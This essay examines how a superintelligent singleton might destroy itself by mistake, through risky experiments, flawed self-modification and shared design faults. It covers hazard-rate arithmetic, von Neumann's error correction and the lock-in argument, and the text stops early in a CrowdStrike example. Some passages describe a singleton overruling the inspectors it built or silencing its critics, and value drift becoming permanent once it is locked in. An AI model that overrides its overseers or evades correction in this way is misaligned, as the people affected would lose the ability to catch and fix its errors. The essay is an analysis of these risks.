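# Self-inflicted catastrophe in a world run by one superintelligence

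## What a singleton is and which outside checks it lacks

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the top and no rival can challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. It comes up mostly in discussions of machines much more intelligent than people, because such a machine could become that agency. Much of that discussion concerns whether the machine would have the right goals. Whether it could make a fatal mistake is a separate question. It might run a physics experiment that destroys everything around it, damage its own mind while trying to improve it, carry a design fault that stays hidden for a thousand years, or misjudge a probability. When a person, firm or country blunders, somebody nearby usually notices, but a singleton may have nobody outside it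 to do so.

### The definition

Bostrom's singleton can "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory. Its domain is whatever lies within its reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

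A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. Bostrom uses "agency" unusually broadly. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, he would count them together as one singleton, and he would also count a moral code whose followers favoured each other so reliably that everyone else found it worth joining. He warns against picturing an enormous, rigid bureaucracy, because a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while its inhabitants pursued their own aims.

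*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. It could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. However, scientists do not all answer to the same boss, and some make their names by finding mistakes in others' work. A lone superintelligence might lack this kind of outside check.

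An agency that could literally prevent every threat to its existence could also prevent its own blunders, which would settle the question of self-inflicted catastrophe. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, expresses doubt that any agency could have this power. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat is inevitable for every possible agency. The most likely candidate is the end of the universe. Another is vacuum decay that began naturally, a change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at about the speed of light.

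The blogger then observes that no agency can bring about an inevitable threat, because it could have refrained. Self-inflicted disasters are therefore all avoidable in principle. A singleton could not have stopped a bubble of decaying vacuum that arrived from a distant galaxy, but if the bubble started in its own particle accelerator, it could have left the accelerator off. It had the power to prevent the disaster but did not know that running the accelerator would cause it. Bostrom's definition is thus best read narrowly, to mean that a singleton can defeat any challenger, which does not make its beliefs true.

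### What outside checks do

An outside check is a person, rival or institution that a decision-maker does not control and that can detect its errors, warn of them or stop them. Such checks helped limit the thalidomide disaster. The West German firm Grünenthal put the sedative on sale in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval because she found the safety data inadequate. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia, independent of the manufacturer, linked the drug to babies born with malformed limbs. This was too late for thousands of children, but countries that had not yet licensed the drug could learn from those that had.

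Bostrom lists several looser ways in which states check one another. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people may leave, technology may reach it from elsewhere, and more successful societies may give its reformers a model. The legal scholar Ilya Somin notes that rivals overthrew Nazi Germany by force, while the example of freer societies helped to bring on the reforms that ended communist rule in the Soviet bloc. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), describes a dilemma that a totalitarian state with free neighbours faces and a world government would not. The state must either let its future leaders see the outside world, which demoralises them, or fall dangerously behind.

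People's ability to leave a country is also a check on its government. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". Emigration lets people escape, and it also gives the government information about its policies. If farmers are leaving, for example, its farm policy may be failing.

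Somin, Caplan and the Cato Institute are concerned with tyranny, which can be perfectly competent. The checks they describe also work against honest mistakes, to the extent that comparison with a neighbour exposes a failing policy as readily as a cruel one. But these checks are slow, and communist governments held Eastern Europe for about forty years before they fell. Such checks protect against stagnation and gradual ruin, but not against an accident that is over in a second. The only useful check against such an accident comes beforehand, from somebody who reads the plan and finds the flaw, or who has the authority to refuse permission.

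By definition, nobody can stop a singleton against its will. People could still detect its mistakes and warn it, if it left them free to criticise it and listened to them. A world republic with a free press would have many critics. But the people under a superintelligent machine would be less capable than it in practically every field, and they may be unable to follow its plans well enough to find what is wrong with them. The machine could appoint copies of itself or subordinate AIs as inspectors, and these might be capable enough, but it would have built them and could overrule them.

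### Learning what is deadly with nobody to watch

It is especially hard to learn what would destroy you, because most learning works by trial and error, and you can't learn from a trial that kills you. Humans and other primates seem to be born predisposed to fear snakes. An ancestor without this predisposition, who investigated snakes the way young animals investigate sticks and pebbles, would not have lived long enough to learn much. Natural selection could produce the fear only because there were many animals, some of which died while others lived to breed. Social animals can learn faster, by seeing what kills their neighbours.

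A singleton has no neighbours to learn from, and its own past contains no fatal errors because it has survived. Its picture of the world is incomplete, like anyone's, and extra computing power will not necessarily reveal a danger that the picture omits. A system can reason flawlessly from everything it has observed and still enter conditions where those observations do not apply.

This reasoning suggests three dangers, one of which is a physics experiment. The singleton's model predicts that the experiment is safe, but the singleton is running it because it does not fully trust the model under those conditions. It therefore cannot fully trust the prediction of safety either.

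The system could also damage itself by modifying its own mind. An obvious failure would be fairly harmless, since the system could notice it and restore an earlier version of itself. A change that seemed like an improvement would be worse if it left the system too impaired to recover, perhaps because it had damaged the system's ability to recognise the problem.

The remaining danger is that a singleton makes a large physical change to itself, and parts that behave well separately interact badly at full scale. London's Millennium Bridge had a mild version of this fault. When it opened in 2000, walkers adjusted their steps to a slight sideways sway, which made the sway larger, and the operators closed the bridge within days. A singleton that rebuilt itself across a planet could set off similar feedback, with nobody outside it to intervene.

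The argument is a good one, but it applies more strongly to a singleton in some of the three cases than in others. Humanity has never seen another civilisation die from an experiment that destroyed its planet, so it has no more examples of this to learn from than a singleton would. A world of many actors does have the advantage that somebody might object beforehand. When a singleton edits its own mind, however, it lacks examples that a world of many superintelligences could provide. If there were a hundred of them and one ruined itself with a bad edit, the other ninety-nine would be warned. A singleton could try to make up for this by building small, isolated minds and testing edits on them. That would help with faults that appear at small scale, but some faults do not, as the bridge shows.

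### Three kinds of loss

A self-inflicted catastrophe is an irrecoverable loss that a system causes through its own mistaken action or design. The loss can be of the system itself, its goals or its domain.

A singleton loses itself when it stops working or decays until it can no longer govern. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, lists among his long-standing worries that a world government might "rot", which would be the slow form of this loss, or commit "civilizational suicide". A reader there objected that when a government kills everyone it rules, the right word is mass murder. The objection is fair, and it shows why the loss of a singleton's domain needs separate treatment from the loss of the singleton itself. A machine could survive intact after ruining the planet it governed, or fail and leave behind a population that got on tolerably well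 without it. A domain can also be lost without anyone dying. Another reader counted as suicide a control so total that no further growth was possible, and thought that leaders might bring it about without realising.

The loss of goals is the strangest of these, because the system may seem to be working better than ever. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how it might happen. Researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that begins to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes are net improvements, but some may introduce value drift, an unintended shift in what it pursues. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, which then stay fixed permanently, including any drift that has already occurred. Yudkowsky was concerned with what this would mean for people. But the AI's original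 goals are also completely defeated, and by the end nobody in charge still holds them or has any reason to regret their loss.

A misaligned singleton, one whose goals conflict with human interests, can also fail by its own standards. According to GreaterWrong, a site that carries discussions from the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. If the singleton never valued that civilisation, destroying it would be a catastrophe for humans but not a mistake by the singleton's own standards. A singleton that wanted only to fill the galaxy with paperclips would make a mistake by those standards if it wrecked its factories or edited itself to want something else. Good values don't prevent such mistakes, since a benevolent singleton can misjudge an experiment as easily as a malevolent one.

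An error also differs from an attack in that no agent wants the loss or works towards it. The powers in Bostrom's definition are aimed at agents that do. Yudkowsky wrote of AI development that "The story isn't about good versus evil", and that the task is so difficult that a single misstep could be fatal. He was writing about human researchers, but a singleton that keeps redesigning itself does the same work. The distinction is less clear when a singleton builds a successor or subordinate that then turns on it. The revolt is an attack, but it results from the singleton's own design mistake.

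### Two opposed effects of unification

Putting one agency in charge removes some sources of catastrophic error. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems, especially arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races lead to mistakes as well as wars, because each laboratory has a reason to cut its tests short if it fears coming second. Having fewer powers also helps because, if fifty governments can each start something that would kill everyone, survival depends on the most reckless of them. Several readers at Overcoming Bias made this case in response to Hanson's worry about collective suicide. One suggested a world government as a way to reduce the number of actors with that ability, and another called international war "the main engine of mass suicide". A third disagreed, arguing that a world government would disarm the warring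 powers but then arm whichever forces it used to enforce its orders, and that killing literally everyone takes detailed monitoring and control, which war does not provide.

The same step removes independent detection. Nobody outside builds a different model of the experiment, or has both the ability to find the flaw and the standing to insist that it be addressed. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, "All the eggs are in one basket", and he accepts that other states would not be able to limit the failure. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. The exposure could also last a very long time, because he thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if its security technology were good enough to stop any internal challenge. A singleton could use the same technology to silence critics, including those who had correctly identified a flaw.

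As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity within itself. These societies could try different policies and supply some of the missing examples. But they would need the singleton's permission, which it could withdraw just when one of them objected to something it was sure about.

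## How small yearly risks add up over millions of years

A singleton stable enough to last a billion years must survive its own mistakes throughout that time. A yearly risk of one in a million is small enough for a government to ignore, but over a billion years it is almost certainly fatal. Long-term survival depends on the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far.

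### Constant and changing hazards

Suppose the hazard rate is h per year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. When h is small, this is almost exactly

S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the probability of surviving T years and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the product hT matters. At one in a billion per year for a billion years, the product is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. At ten in a billion, the product is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Hazards from independent sources add together, so ten separate faults at one in a billion each are as bad as one fault at ten in a billion.

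The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a 2024 EA Forum post, Matthew Rendall calculates that at this rate humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. He finds the first number plausible and the second much too low, which suggests to him that a constant rate is the wrong assumption.

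If the hazard changes over time, h(t) being its value in year t, the formula needs the total of all the yearly hazards:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this total, taken over all future time, "cumulative risk". The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if cumulative risk is finite. A hazard that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, makes cumulative risk infinite. So does a hazard that falls towards zero too slowly.

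The table compares three yearly risks that all start at 0.1%. One stays constant. Another is 1/(1000 + t) after t years, which eventually falls as 1/t. The third is 1000/(1000 + t)², which eventually falls as 1/t².

| Years survived | Constant | Falling as 1/t | Falling as 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 40% |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 37% |
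| 1 billion | effectively 0 | 0.0001% | 37% |

With the 1/t hazard, the total grows logarithmically and without limit, so in the long run every tenfold increase in time cuts the chance of survival to a tenth. With the 1/t² hazard, the total never exceeds 1, so the chance of survival never drops below 37%.

This condition concerns survival over infinite time, and it can mislead over shorter periods. A 1/t hazard a thousand times smaller than the one in the table would still be fatal eventually, but it would leave a 98.6% chance of surviving a billion years. A hazard with a finite total of 50 would leave almost no chance of long-term survival. For a singleton that cares about the next billion years, the size of the total over those years matters more than whether the sum converges.

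Improving safety is not enough if danger grows too quickly. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures divide the hazard at time t by (1 + t)², while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14%. With the same safety measures but a k of 1.5, the chance is zero.

### State risks and step risks

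Some dangers don't grow with time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a particular condition, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since the chance of a large impact rises the longer humanity waits without a way to deflect them. A step risk arises only during the change and generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes. Humanity therefore has a reason to leave a risky state quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a risky step.

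A design fault that only a rare combination of conditions would trigger is a state risk, and it adds to the total risk every year until the singleton removes the fault. A physics experiment is a step risk, and so is an upgrade to the singleton's own mind, although an upgrade can also introduce a new fault, which is a state risk from then on.

The risks of individual steps, such as upgrades, add up if there are enough steps. If each upgrade has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system, a singleton that makes a thousand upgrades and then stops has a 99.9% chance of surviving them. One that upgrades every year forever faces the equivalent of a constant risk of one in a million per year. Repeating an experiment adds risk each time if any run could go wrong by chance, but repeating it under the same conditions adds almost none if the outcome depends on a fixed law of nature, because the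 first run mostly settles whether it is safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also ask whether running experiments faster makes disaster more likely. They describe a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way. In this model, running the experiments sooner brings any disaster forward but does not make it more likely. Speed would add risk if running experiments at the same time were more dangerous than running them in sequence. A singleton has no rival to race, so it could run them in sequence.

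### When the hazard may not exist

So far the hazard rate has been a known number, but a singleton will often not know whether a particular danger is real. Suppose there is an even chance that its design has no fatal fault, so that h = 0, and an even chance that it has one with a hazard of one in a million per year. It is tempting to average these to one in two million, which would give a 0.7% chance of surviving ten million years. This is a mistake, because the fault is either there the whole time or never there. The singleton should average the survival probabilities instead:

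S(T) = ½ + ½ exp(−T/1,000,000)

This gives 68% after a million years and just over 50% after ten million, levelling off at 50%. Rendall makes the same point about dangers that may turn out to be impossible, quoting the economist Talbot Page's remark that "there is only one 'trial'".

The result fits the condition for indefinite survival. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the fault does not exist. After a million years the probability of a fault has dropped from 50% to 27%, and after ten million it is about 1 in 22,000. The hazard rate that a survivor should assign therefore falls, quickly enough for its total to stay finite, even though nothing in the machine has become safer. (A clean record is much weaker evidence about a fault whose trigger has not yet had a chance to occur.)

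Uncertainty about the size of a hazard has a similar effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. Giving equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01% yields an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, the same as a constant hazard of 0.017% per year. This rate is much closer to the lower estimate because that estimate is correct in nearly all the futures in which anyone survives.

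However, the 50% floor depends on the chance that the hazard is exactly zero. If the better possibility is one in a billion per year, the chance of surviving a billion years is only 18%, and it keeps falling after that. The floor also depends on there being only one suspected fault. With ten independent ones, each with a 50% chance of existing, the chance that none exists is 1 in 1,024, and a planet-sized machine could have far more than ten.

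### Thorstad's argument and the replies

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue that believing existential risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who worry about it hold both beliefs, the second because the future could be so long. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk r, and the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r centuries. The future is worth four centuries at 20% risk per century and 999 at 0.1%. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century, because later centuries remain just as dangerous.

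A long future therefore needs a sharp and lasting fall in risk. Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which holds that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 1%, the same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value of the cut falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long.

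Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. One reason, growing international unity, bears directly on the case for a singleton. A united humanity would consider everyone's interest in survival, while a nation considers mainly its own. But several nations already have at least 5% of the world's people, so unification would make survival at most twenty times as important to the decision-maker. He thinks the required fall in risk is orders of magnitude larger. This argument is about motivation, but a singleton might also be much more capable. Thorstad acknowledges that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he leaves this possibility aside as too difficult to settle in one paper.

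Rendall replies that the arrival of superintelligent AI is largely a step risk, which might not persist once humanity had survived it, and that a benign singleton might permanently neutralise the other dangers. He would put the probability of something securing humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was his subjective judgement. Even 5% would be enough for his purpose, because a 5% chance of an enormous future is still enormous in expectation.

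The reply works well against a permanent 20% risk per century, but it assumes that the singleton brings no lasting risk of its own. If the singleton ended war, engineered plagues and every other outside danger, but had a one-in-a-million chance each year of making a fatal mistake, the risk per century would fall from 20% to 0.01%. The expected time to disaster would still be only a million years, and the chance of surviving a billion years would be almost zero.

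Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, technology A sets the most that society could consume, society consumes a share x of it, and the hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, with β larger than α. If consumption stays fixed while technology improves, x shrinks as 1/A and the hazard as 1/A^(β−α). For example, if β − α = 1, technology grows at 2% a year and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, cumulative risk is 0.05, which leaves a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner who weighs consumption against danger can choose a path with finite cumulative risk if the value of extra consumption declines steeply enough.

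Thorstad objected that an earlier model by Aschenbrenner made consumption, not technology, the source of danger, and that real societies don't allocate resources optimally. In the newer model, technology can raise the hazard. Carl Shulman, quoted by a reader in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the earlier version treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. This objection is serious for a world of competing states, but a singleton would make one decision for everyone.

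Unlike the model's planner, a singleton about to destroy itself by mistake does not know how the hazard depends on technology and spending, so it may spend heavily on the wrong dangers. Safety measures can also create dangers. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid-deflection technology, which somebody could use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

### Maturity and stagnation

A singleton could limit its step risks by taking no more steps. It might deliberately freeze its technology and design, or it might reach technological maturity, where it has developed practically everything that physics allows. If reaching maturity took a thousand dangerous steps, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the singleton would have about a 90% chance of surviving them all.

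Its state risks would remain. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, stagnation holds the hazard at its current level forever, which makes a catastrophe eventually certain. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and enough repetitions would presumably kill everyone. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero, because growth brings forward technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety.

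Greater technological power does not by itself lower the hazard. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a world run by transformative AI in which no one acts to reduce existential risk, and faster growth raises the hazard. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it every year. If that amount were one in a billion, the chance of survival would fall to 37% after about 45,000 years. In another version, the hazard approaches a ceiling, which leads back to the case of a constant hazard. These results depend on the lack of any effort to reduce risk, so they don't predict what would happen under a careful singleton, but they do show that its care, rather than growth, would have to lower the hazard.

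If some state risk remains, a mature singleton faces a constant yearly hazard, as a stagnant one does, but how long it is likely to last depends heavily on the size of that hazard. At one in a million per year, its expected lifetime would be a million years. At one in a million billion, it would have a 99.9999% chance of lasting a billion years. Stopping development early would preserve faults that it might have learned to repair, while continuing would expose it to the risks of more experiments and upgrades. It could stop experimenting and keep looking for faults, but each repair would change a working system and so carry some risk.

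## What copies and error correction can protect

Some repairs leave a system's design unchanged. If a stray particle flips a bit in a computer's memory, the machine can restore the bit from a copy. The strongest case that a singleton could last for millions of years starts from repairs of this kind. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if nobody could match its military and economic power. The paper claims that this is technically feasible but doesn't predict that it will happen.

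### How majority voting works

The simplest form of digital error correction is to store or compute the same thing several times and take the most common result. Suppose three units answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two units are. The chance that one particular pair is wrong while the third unit is right is p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is p³. The total is

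3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each unit is wrong with probability 0.001, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a million. With five units, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million times, and each further pair of units cuts the error rate by a factor of nearly 300. Voting only helps if each unit is right more often than not. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

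A long computation is harder to protect than a single answer because errors accumulate. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) gives the example of a memory that sends a signal round a loop. If each cycle has a 0.1% chance of error, the memory is only 57% likely to be right after a thousand cycles, and eventually it is no better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) notes more generally that information held during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it.

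Voting at every step would stop the errors building up, but the part that counts the votes can fail too. If each input is wrong with probability η and the counter fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The result of a vote can't be more reliable than the part that counts the votes. If that part fails at a small rate ε, repeated voting holds the error just above ε. If ε is more than one in six, the chance of error approaches 50% however often the units vote. Von Neumann's first full construction needed parts with a failure rate below 0.73%. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists later designs that work at any rate below one in six, for circuits in which each part sends its output to only one other part.

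### The cost of reliable computation

That first construction was also impractical, because it roughly tripled the number of parts for every consecutive step. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more parts than there are electrons in the universe, by von Neumann's estimate.

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires are active, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are, it means "no". After each operation, a restoring stage combines signals from different wires to bring the bundle closer to all active or all inactive. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, an operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires in a bundle, and about three times in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and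 that a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

Suppose a computation of w operations must have at most a 1% chance of failing. Each operation can then have about a 0.01/w chance of failing. Since the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, the number of copies has to grow only as the logarithm of w. The corrected computation therefore takes about w log w operations. Going from a million operations to a trillion requires less than twice as many copies of each part.

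Von Neumann's argument for this was heuristic. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof, and with examples for which no method uses fewer parts. But Pippenger showed that for almost all functions, a constant multiple of the original number of parts is enough. One of his schemes alternates computing steps with correcting steps, which roughly doubles the running time, provided each part works at least 98.4% of the time.

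Finnveden and colleagues name two assumptions behind these methods. One is that the data are discrete. A bit has only two permitted values, so a correction can restore it exactly, but a small error in a continuous quantity can go unnoticed. Von Neumann estimated that even with 20,000 wires carrying a continuous quantity, the error would be at least about 1% per operation. Discrete data are easy to ensure, since almost all AI already runs on discrete numbers and a digital machine can imitate an analogue one as precisely as necessary.

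The other assumption is that errors are independent, at least to some degree. This is reasonable for stray particles and worn-out components, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it. Von Neumann assumed independence to keep the mathematics simple, but thought it more realistic for malfunctions to depend on one another and on the state of the whole network. He also found that an error could persist in a feedback loop if a signal kept returning to the same part, so he shuffled the wires between rounds.

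### Keeping a petabyte for a billion years

In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (eight million billion bits) intact for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. The reply used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 15 in a trillion per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value every day, any given bit will almost certainly last, but the petabyte will pick up a million or more errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving unchanged.

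This protects data against stray particles, but not against earthquakes or somebody deleting the wrong file. The reply therefore added five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and the institution notices any loss and replaces the copy within a day, then according to the reply there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site always has the data. Five copies at each of the five sites take up 25 petabytes in all. The reader wondered whether a singleton would give up 96% of its storage for this. According to the reply, it could avoid doing so by protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

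The arithmetic is right, but the 99.96% comes from multiplying the chances of losing each of the five sites, as if the losses were independent. On that basis, the chance of losing all five at once is about one in 2.7 trillion per year. A shared cause with even a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying them all would be thousands of times more likely, and would reduce the chance of keeping the data for a billion years to about 37%.

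### From stored data to a stable institution

Finnveden and colleagues extend the argument from data to everything the institution needs. It could spread its AI systems, and the resources to rebuild, across the Earth and eventually across space. It could also store whole minds. If a new dilemma arose, it could revive an AI that understood its founding purpose and ask for its view, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Accidents large enough to destroy a site are rare and usually obvious, so the institution could replace each lost copy before it lost the next. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the institution.

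They think natural catastrophes are a minor threat. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, it would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions mainly threaten the whole world by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological viruses evolve through copying errors, so exact copying also makes it harder for something like a computer virus to evolve by accident.

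Formation Research, a group concerned with the dangers of lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values in this way. It says nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction argument since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced it, so its agreement adds little evidence beyond the original argument.

Even perfectly stored goals would not guarantee stable behaviour, because AI systems must keep learning, and what they learn might change what they pursue. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. If a job required long experience, supervisors with less exposure to the same information could watch for dangerous behaviour. For a major decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them argue. It could also take a majority vote among many AIs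 with slightly different backgrounds, which would cancel out drift that was effectively random. If some line of thought kept causing trouble, a cautious institution could refuse to pursue it and settle for an option that was clearly not catastrophic. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress altogether.

### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

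They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long while stagnating completely. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, which takes more technology than exists now. It might meet aliens as powerful as itself. It could also encounter physical events that nobody has predicted, since people have studied a 13-billion-year-old universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society probably could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. They list alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable resources and any event that disrupts the whole universe as the final limits on stability.

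These judgements are about whether somebody could build such an institution with enough effort and care, not about how likely a particular singleton would be to survive.

### When the machine works correctly and the answer is wrong

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data faithfully and executes its instructions as written. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it does not prevent bad results that come from processing data correctly. If a program for designing bridges contains the wrong figure for the strength of steel, five copies and a daily vote will preserve that figure for a billion years. Every copy will calculate the same unsafe design, so the vote will not detect the error.

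A false conclusion can spread through an institution in the same way. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI finds an argument for a new design of pleasure-producing matter that is supposedly twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but the other AIs accept it because of a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among them. The civilisation then fills its territory with the wrong kind of matter, even though its goal has not changed. The reader doubted that anyone could build a filter to block every argument of this kind.

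The reply broadly accepted the objection. It suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. It also offered the guess that a competent civilisation would probably get things right where correctness was well defined, partly because enough open-minded people with unlimited time would find it hard to stay wrong permanently. This is plausible for a debate that can continue after a mistake, but even a temporary error can destroy a civilisation if it leads to an irreversible action.

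### Accidental mistakes

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems that share an institution's goals would be "exceptionally unlikely to ever destabilize" it. Such systems would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't search for the most damaging action, as an enemy would. Since the institution is already stable, they reason, mistakes not aimed at its weak points should hardly ever bring it down.

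The inference is sound for small, unrelated mistakes. Suppose an institution has five sites, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disabling accident each day. The chance that all five have one on the same day is one in a million billion. An enemy could arrange for the accidents to coincide, but an institution whose staff all share its goals has no such enemy inside it.

Copies offer less protection when one decision affects every site. Five aligned systems that all believe a faulty upgrade is safe will competently install it everywhere. Because the institution coordinates the installation, the sites can all fail together without anyone planning it. An experiment that could destroy the whole domain is worse still, since no site would be left to recover from.

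Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this exception in a footnote, giving the example of physicists who accidentally set off vacuum decay. They reply that such actions are rare, that an institution could be exceptionally careful about them without using many resources, and that the total risk might be small even without such care. But the risk from rare actions still adds up over a long enough life. If the institution took one such action each century, each of a new kind and with its own one-in-a-million chance of disaster, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years. Being careful also takes few resources only if the institution can tell which actions are dangerous, and a shared false belief could prevent it from doing so.

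An institution could reduce the danger by making some global actions local. For example, it could install an upgrade at one site and wait a century before installing it at the next. This would catch a fault that appeared within the century and damaged only the first site, but it would not help with an experiment whose first failure reached every site.

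## Common-mode failure when every copy shares one design

Software companies routinely send an update to every customer at once, and sometimes the update is faulty. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a bad file to computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, restarted and crashed again. The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By Microsoft's count, it disabled about 8.5 million devices, which was under 1% of all Windows devices according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The outage disrupted hospitals and airlines.

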